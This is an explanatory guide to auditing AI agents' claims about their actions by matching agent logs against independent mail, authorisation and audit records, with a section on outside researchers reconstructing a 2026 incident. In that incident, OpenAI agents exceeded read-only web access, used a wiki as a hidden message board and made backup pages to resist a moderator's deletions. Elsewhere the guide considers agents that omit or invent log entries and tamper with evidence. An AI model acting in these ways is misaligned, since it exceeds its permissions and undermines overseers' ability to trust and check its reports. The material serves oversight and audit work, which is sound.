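3. An auditor who reads only that log must therefore reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second version, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. The only safe verdict is "undecidable".
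4. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints make no difference, because the software calculates them from the entries, and the entries are the same.
5. A mail gateway's log would differ between the two versions, because the third email had to pass through the gateway.

The gateway's entry proves only that the third email went out. To show that nobody approved it, the auditor also needs a complete approval record that the agent doesn't write.

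A claim that the agent sent only approved emails is much easier to disprove than to support. One unapproved email disproves it, even if half the other records are missing. Supporting it requires records that would have revealed any unapproved email, and a matching approval for every email in them.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the independent records are accurate and that the agent may leave actions out of its log but never invents them. The second assumption is generous, since half of the faults that Dai and colleagues planted were inventions. The possibility of invented entries is one reason to match records in both directions. Even with accurate records, no check can rule out that an action bypassed every recorded route. For example, if the assistant also has a login to a personal webmail account, the office gateway will not record what it sends from there.

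### Six steps for checking a claim

The procedure below follows Zhao's method and spells out the matching steps. Zhao adapts the method from financial auditing, where auditors test separately whether recorded events happened and whether the books include every event.

1. **State the claim, the period and the policy.** "The assistant handles our email properly" is too vague to check. "The owner approved every email that the assistant sent outside the firm in March" is specific enough, once the firm has written down what counts as approval. The policy might let the owner approve a batch of emails at once, for example.
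2. **Name the records and their writers.** At least one has to be an independent record that the person checking can obtain.
3. **Confirm that each record covers the period.** Google's delivery records last only 30 days, so the firm needs to export them during the month, not afterwards.
4. **Match the records in both directions.** Start from each entry in the agent log and look for it in the independent record, then do the reverse.
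5. **Sort the mismatches by cause.** Many will turn out to be innocent.
6. **Give a verdict.** The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if the records cover every action and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the report should name the record that would have settled it.

The firm should agree on how it will decide the verdict before anyone reads the records. Otherwise someone who dislikes the result can redefine "approval" afterwards.

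The third step includes checking that the records are complete, as well as checking their dates. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a company that collected data from 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its readings might have been incomplete. In 74 of those cases, the reading was exactly the maximum length the company's software could take in. A fingerprint of an incomplete reading would be correct, but it would cover only part of the data.

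An audit export can have the same problem. If it contains exactly 5,000 rows, the owner should find out whether 5,000 is the export limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who wrote the paper, recommend that every important record come with a note of whether the collection finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why.

### Four emails under one policy

In an example from Zhao, a firm's document agent summarises files and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

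To make this checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant for each email, which is permission to send a particular attachment to a particular recipient. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log. An authorisation server, which issues grants, logs each approval. The mail gateway logs each delivery and calculates a fingerprint of the attachment.

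| Email | Agent log | Authorisation log | Gateway log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19, 4 March | Names a grant | A person approved that grant four seconds before delivery | Delivered, with the approved recipient and attachment | Meets the policy |
| tx-23, 6 March | Has a confirmation from the chat window but names no grant | Complete for the period, with no matching grant | Delivered to an outside address | Breaks the policy |
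| tx-31 | Names no grant and lacks a reference number | The firm lost that hour's entries when it moved its storage | Delivered | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 contradicts the claim about March, whatever the truth about the last two. The confirmation isn't an independent record of approval, because the agent's own interface wrote it, though the user may well have clicked "confirm" and meant it. The AIMS draft on agent identity also says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

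The finding on tx-23 depends on the authorisation log being complete. The log for tx-31 is missing entries. No surviving record contains a grant, but the lost entries might have contained one. Zhao therefore treats the loss as a record-keeping failure to report separately, not as a breach of P-7.

The auditor can't call the fourth email a breach without knowing who sent it, because P-7 covers only what the agent sends. The email may look worse than tx-23 because the agent log doesn't mention it at all, but a person could have sent it, since people use the same account. If the agent sent it, it could have used a route it doesn't log, or the software could have dropped the entry by mistake. The log passes verification, but without an outside checkpoint, that doesn't rule out that someone removed the entry and rebuilt the chain.

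The firm's settings would have shown an auditor only what the agent was able to do in March, not what it did. They let the agent email any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer, and they included an approval step.

Several changes would make next month's check easier. The agent could log a reference number with every email, and the gateway could record which program sent it. Someone outside the firm could hold a checkpoint of the agent log. The gateway could refuse to deliver any email that has no matching grant, which would have stopped tx-23. Zhao invented these records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent, so the example doesn't show how often a real check would end in "undecidable".

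The owner of the small firm probably has no authorisation server, and a click on "approve" in the assistant's chat window has the same weakness as the confirmation for tx-23. The owner could instead send approvals from an account that the assistant can't use, quoting the recipient and the text of the email. Quoting the text matters because approval to "reply to the supplier" doesn't cover a promise to pay by Friday. Many logs wouldn't help to check this either. For example, the seven fields that AIMS requires in an audit entry include the action but not details such as the recipient.

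### Comparing 120, 123 and 118 emails

Suppose the small firm's agent log lists 120 emails sent from the office account in March. The mail gateway, or the provider's delivery record if the firm has no gateway, lists 123, and the Sent folder contains 118.

The extra three at the gateway could mean that the assistant sent emails that its log omits. The two missing from the Sent folder could mean that someone deleted them. Before considering either, the owner should rule out some ordinary causes:

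- The records may use different time zones, so that an email sent late on 31 March counts as April in one of them.
- The gateway may list each recipient separately. One email to four suppliers would then explain the whole difference of three.
- The Sent folder may group several replies into one conversation.
- The owner may have sent some emails from a phone, and the account may send automatic replies.
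- The agent log may include emails that the mail service refused to send.
- Someone may have moved copies from the Sent folder to a project folder.

Even after these corrections, totals can't show which emails match. If the agent log omits one email and lists another that never went out, its total will still be correct, so the owner has to match the emails one by one. The table shows the results of the owner's matching for the March records, and the numbers add up to the same 120, 123 and 118.

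| In the agent log | At the gateway | In the Sent folder | Emails | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 112 | Whether the recipients agree |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5 | Whether someone moved or deleted the copy |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | Whether it went to a colleague, so that it never reached the gateway |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | Whether the mail service refused it |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5 | Whether a person sent it |
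| No | Yes | No | 1 | Who sent it, and what it contained |

The totals differ by only three and two, but 14 emails are missing from at least one record. The gateway has six emails that the agent log lacks, and the agent log has three that the gateway lacks, so their totals differ by three. The email in the last row deserves attention first because it has neither a log entry nor a copy in the mailbox. The owner can get the recipient's address from the gateway and ask the recipient for the text.

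The best way to match emails is by message ID. If the agent log doesn't record it, the owner has to match by recipient, subject and time, and may not be able to tell apart two similar emails sent within a minute of each other.

Each genuine item should also match only one entry. Dai and colleagues asked an AI model to add invented entries that their comparison would miss. The original rule accepted 35 that repeated something genuine. After they limited each genuine item to one match, the comparison caught all 50 attempts in the next round. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one program, so a person will still need to check some mismatches.

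The verdict depends on the claim. Suppose the claim is that the agent log lists every email the assistant sent outside the firm in March. The provider's records show that the owner sent five of the six emails missing from the log from a phone. If the records show that the assistant's app sent the sixth, they contradict the claim. If they don't identify the sender, the claim is undecidable. If they show that the owner sent the sixth too, they support the claim, as long as the gateway covers the whole month and every route the assistant could have used.

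### How to read a gap

Five emails appear in the agent log and at the gateway but not in the Sent folder. Suppose the provider's audit log contains deletion entries for four of them.

For each of those four, the owner knows that a copy existed, which account removed it from the folder, and when. The owner may also be able to recover the text. If the entries name the assistant's separate account, they contradict a claim that the assistant deleted none of its sent mail in March. They don't show why the assistant deleted the mail.

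The fifth email has no deletion entry, so the owner can't yet say that anyone deleted it. The program that sent it may not have saved a copy. Someone may have moved it to another folder, which Microsoft doesn't log by default. The service may also have failed to record a deletion, or the entry may have expired. The owner should first search the whole mailbox, including the archive.

The next step is to check whether the audit log was working at the time. If it contains ordinary entries from other people for the same hour, a missing deletion entry is some evidence that nobody deleted the email. If it has no entries from anyone during a busy morning, the fault is probably in the log. The owner can also test the log by deleting a harmless email in the same way and seeing whether an entry appears.

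Some gaps will remain unexplained, and Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. Treating every gap as a breach would be unfair, since the cause may be a storage fault unrelated to the agent. But if a missing record always counts in the agent's favour, whoever runs the agent has little reason to protect the records. A firm can avoid both problems by making a named person responsible for each record and treating its loss as that person's failure, separately from any verdict on the agent.

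Missing evidence also makes future checks less of a deterrent. In a 2026 economic model by Gans and Holden, audits deter misconduct only if the evidence survives. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) adds that when agents can reach the evidence, more credible audits give them a stronger incentive to tamper with it. A firm should therefore put its records out of the agent's reach before it starts regular checks.

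### How outsiders reconstructed the DseWiki activity

In 2026, four researchers reconstructed a large amount of agent activity without access to the agents or the company that ran them. They used a record that neither the agents nor the company had written.

The agents were working on timed research questions inside OpenAI and were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. But from late May, they posted answers and messages to one another on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

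By then, much of the material was no longer on the wiki's pages because a volunteer moderator had taken it for spam and spent weeks deleting it by hand. At the busiest stage, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, according to Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*. The agents tried to preserve their messages by making backup pages.

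The researchers used the wiki software's edit history to rebuild most of the deleted pages. A few are permanently lost because DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and another site that the agents used has a threshold of 100. An investigator who didn't know about these thresholds might suspect that someone had removed the short messages on purpose.

The edit history was an independent record, but the agents had written some of its contents. They chose their own names, such as "OAIResearchMar26", and the dates in those names are misleading because each agent had apparently been given a different, random date as the current date. The wiki's server recorded the real time of each edit and the IP address it came from. Anyone reading a provider's audit log should likewise distinguish what the assistant wrote, such as an email's subject line, from what the service recorded, such as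 the time and the account.

The researchers used the server's data to work out who ran the agents. About 98.5% of some 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. That alone is weak evidence, because many other companies use Azure too. The attribution became much stronger because, within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI publicly lists as belonging to its page-fetching tool. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

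The researchers could not answer some questions without records that only OpenAI had. They could not see the agents' reasoning, which they thought would reveal much more about motives. They also could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or a test.

The edit history covered only one site, and the agents had used others. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more of them after the report came out. Fortune (2026) reports that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times and had included their queries for crime data in the requests.

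The researchers found about 18,000 posts, about 17,000 of them edits on DseWiki, while news reports gave a total of more than 15,000. These totals may cover different sites or periods. The researchers explain what their public data leaves out, including personal information and nearly all human activity on the wiki. But they kept the moderator's deletions, so a reader can see that a person removed the pages.

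People outside OpenAI might not have learned of the wiki without this work. Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI began on 21 June, and the agents almost entirely stopped posting the next day. OpenAI said in September that it had considered the incident similar to others it had already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

### Who should do the checking

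The person or program that compares the records also needs to be somewhat independent of the agent. *HANSARD* objects that in current systems "the record is produced by the suspects", and an auditor can also be too closely connected to the agents being audited.

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an auditor's independence is a matter of degree. Their protocol gives each audit three grades from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the agent, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify.

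| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | What evidence the auditor uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or the people who run it | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | Logs that a provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the agent's owner pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with outside witnesses |
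| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that proves which code wrote them |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three column grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the same AI model as the agent and relies on the agent's own account, the audit gets a 0. An auditor who doesn't know what technology the agent uses can't get more than 1 for the second column. A named person, not an AI system, has to sign the final opinion.

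The second column matters because similar models tend to miss the same things. If *n* auditors make mistakes with a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven families of models that delivered roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were rating text, so a panel checking logs might do better or worse. Still, an owner who asks three chatbots to review the assistant's log should not count their agreement as three opinions.

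Ghanem and Al-Bander also used their model to estimate how many missed faults different audits would catch. A second agent from the same family, working for an internal team with ordinary provider logs, would find and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and that left a record in those logs. Other plausible assumptions gave figures from 2.0% to 15.7%. In the worst case they considered, an outside firm using the agent's own family of models would catch 8.9% of missed faults, compared with 51.6% for an internal team that used different technology and stronger evidence. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they suggest that hiring an outside firm achieves little if it runs the same model as the agent.

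Very different audits can get the same overall grade. That internal team's audit gets only a 1, as do other audits that would catch nothing in the worst case. An audit report should therefore give all three grades.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why a single grade for independence isn't enough. METR took no payment from OpenAI, which made it more independent than an auditor the company had hired. But its investigators worked mainly from transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied. They also concentrated on 7 to 13 July, after the agents had stopped posting on DseWiki, and METR's report doesn't explicitly mention the wiki. The DseWiki researchers could see far less, but OpenAI did not choose what they saw.

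The small firm could ask its accountant to do the monthly comparison by hand, using records that come straight from the mail provider. The accountant gets a 2 in the first column because the firm pays them. A person who repeats the check without AI shares none of the assistant's technology, which earns a 3 if the data also comes by a separate route. Unsigned provider logs get only a 1, so the whole audit gets a 1. That seems harsh for a mail provider with no stake in the dispute, since Ghanem and Al-Bander mainly have in mind logs from the agent's own provider. The accountant should still download the records directly, because the owner, or any agent with access to the owner's computer, could alter an export that passes through it.
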